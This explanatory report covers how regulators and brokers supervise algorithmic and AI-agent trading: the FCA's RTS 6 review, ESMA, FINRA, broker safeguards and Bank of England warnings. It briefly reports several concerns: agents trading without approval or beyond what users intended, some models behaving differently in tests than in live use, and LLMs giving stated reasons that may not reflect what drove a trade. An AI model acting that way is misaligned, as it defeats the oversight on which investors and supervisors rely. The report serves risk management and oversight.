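In August 2025 the FCA published a review of how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, comply with the UK's version of RTS 6. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings. Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018, and all ten firms had adequate controls on outgoing orders, but other practices varied considerably.

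| Area | Good practice | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | External auditors review it, and the firm tracks their recommendations | Old policies; nothing on IT outsourcing or compliance training |
| Compliance staff | They question developers about how an algorithm will behave | They know too little to challenge the traders |
| List of algorithms | It gives each one's purpose, owner, markets, limits and approved operators | It leaves out who may operate an algorithm |
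| Changes | Staff look for material changes that someone has wrongly classed as minor | No written definition of a material change; no reports to the board |
| Simulation | Many kinds of stress, with recent events | Few scenarios, or no written procedure |
| Automatic limits | An internal server stops an order that breaches one | Nobody clearly owns the limits |

Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. This guards against misclassifying changes, but a manager who approves fifty trivial changes a week may stop reading them, as reviewers do with alerts.

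The FCA writes of "some", "many" and "most" firms without giving numbers, so the review doesn't show how common each weakness is among the ten firms reviewed or in the industry. It also doesn't describe any tests the FCA itself ran on the firms' controls, so its findings on documents are firmer than its findings on whether the controls work. The review doesn't discuss news trading or LLMs.

Every firm received individual feedback. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom-of-information request, adds that the regulator used attestations with two firms. An attestation is a firm's formal confirmation that it has done what it promised. By September 2025 the FCA had made no further data requests, although only weeks had passed.

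### Who answers when bought software fails

An EU investment firm that buys or rents a trading algorithm remains, in ESMA's words, "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. If an outside company's LLM misreads the Norvane headline and the firm sends the order, the supervisor will hold the firm to account. The firm can require the vendor by contract to meet technical requirements that the firm can't meet itself, and it might recover some of its loss under that contract, but the regulatory duty stays with the firm.

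A firm buying a trading algorithm has to consider how much the vendor will disclose, because ESMA expects the firm to understand the algorithm's design, testing and operation, and to have access to the test documents and records. At some firms in the FCA's review, staff didn't have a good technical understanding of how third-party algorithms had been developed, and firms using such algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. A company that sells access to a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to disclose its training data. If it doesn't, the firm has to rely on its own replay and seeded tests, and on limits set outside the model.

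When one firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them, ESMA treats the executing firm as an algorithmic trader too, so both may be responsible. If the firm generating the orders is a foreign company without EU authorisation as an investment firm, only the executing EU firm is responsible.

Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and stay in continuous contact with people who know the details. ESMA concludes that algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This is difficult for an LLM because its stated reason for a trade may not be what produced the trade. Compliance staff can still learn what information the model receives, which limits apply to it, which tests it failed, and who can switch it off.

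Article 9 of RTS 6 requires the firm to assess and validate its algorithms, governance, business continuity plans and overall compliance every year. The risk management function has the main responsibility. Internal audit, if the firm has it, reviews the resulting report, and senior management approves it. ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and justify any control they leave out. It also tells supervisors to look at how the assessment deals with AI. A yearly report is too infrequent for models that change several times a year, so it should draw on the quarterly reviews and on the tests after each change.

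The EU's AI Act adds little to these duties for most trading systems. According to ESMA's February 2026 briefing, AI-based algorithmic trading is not a high-risk use under the Act, though the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review, and its account does not mention adding trading to the list. A system that deals directly with the public, such as a trading assistant in a broker's app, may still have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

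International guidance is moving towards risk-based approval rules. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published its final recommendations on AI. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB wants firms to define when an AI agent must ask for human approval. The four tiers for news trades are one way to do that. The FSB also dropped a draft recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways.

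### Supervision guidance in the United States

FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09 (2015) suggests practices for algorithmic trading in five areas: risk assessment, software development, testing, trading systems and compliance. A later rule requires anyone at a broker who is mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm to register as a securities trader, so developers share some responsibility with the trading desk.

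Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He wants an accountable person to look at the models and their results. FINRA's 2026 oversight report names AI agents as a new area of risk. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, the report's concerns are that agents might act without approval or exceed what the user intended, and that their decisions can be hard to follow. FINRA recommends that brokers add safeguards, track what agents do and decide where a person needs to oversee them.

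### When the customer is the only supervisor

At a trading firm, risk officers, compliance staff and internal auditors share the work of overseeing automated trading. A private investor with a trading agent has no such staff. Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, so its customers must oversee them alone.

Other brokers have similar terms, though their safeguards differ more. Finder's *What happens to your money* compares their disclosures and finds that they all leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

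| Product | Main safeguards | What they leave open for news trades |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Separate account; approval of each trade by default | The customer can turn approval off |
| Public Agents | The customer approves each agent before it starts | The approval covers trades on news that doesn't exist yet |
| SoFi Composer | The customer sets the rules and can test them on past data | Past data may contain no forgeries |
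| Coinbase for Agents | Separate account; caps on capital and trade size | Caps limit the loss but don't check the story |

Caps on transaction size help most when nobody is monitoring the system. On February 22, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and sent everything it held, about $250,000 by its own account. The agent wasn't connected to a broker, but a cap would have stopped the same mistake in a brokerage account. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which compensates customers whose assets are missing when an American broker fails, does not cover an agent's bad trades.

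Automation attracts some customers because they want to supervise less. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes an investor whose Claude agents work around the clock on his laptop, and a 19-year-old who likes making money "without having to lift a finger". The 19-year-old's account at Public grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. This is one person's result over a short period, and it doesn't show how the agent would respond to a false news story. The head of Moomoo's American business expects agents to execute about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of 2026.

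In June 2026, Representatives Foster and Sherman and five other House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chairman to ask who is responsible when customers trade through AI agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Their 13 questions included whether a broker keeps all its duties when a customer uses an outside agent, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents act on outdated or manipulated information or on social media rumours.

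The members requested answers by July 31. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by August 13. One personal blog is weak evidence, however, and the SEC may have replied since. *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that in October the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told investment advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands". The remark was about professional advisers and doesn't settle what a broker owes a customer who connects an agent.

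A broker's terms can allocate losses between the broker and its customer, but they don't cancel the broker's duties to regulators. The American market access rule still requires automatic limits on orders, for example.

The Bank of England doubts that human approval can be the main safeguard as AI agents spread. In mid-2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that relying on a person "for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank and other institutions are studying how the design of agents could lead to herding, and whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk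 triggering market meltdowns*. If so, careful testing before launch can't replace checks on live trades.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November. It examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These warnings concern possible events, and Breeden said that investors still used AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research. But no customer can see whether thousands of other agents are about to make the same trade. A broker can at least see the agents on its own platform, so it is better placed to limit their combined orders.

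A customer can test an agent before trusting it. On Robinhood, the customer can turn on trade approvals and reject every proposal for the first month, so that the agent places no orders. For each proposal, the customer opens the original source and records the news, the price at the time, and the price a week later. If the agent proposes a purchase based on an old story or a rumour, the customer should keep approvals on for every trade based on news.
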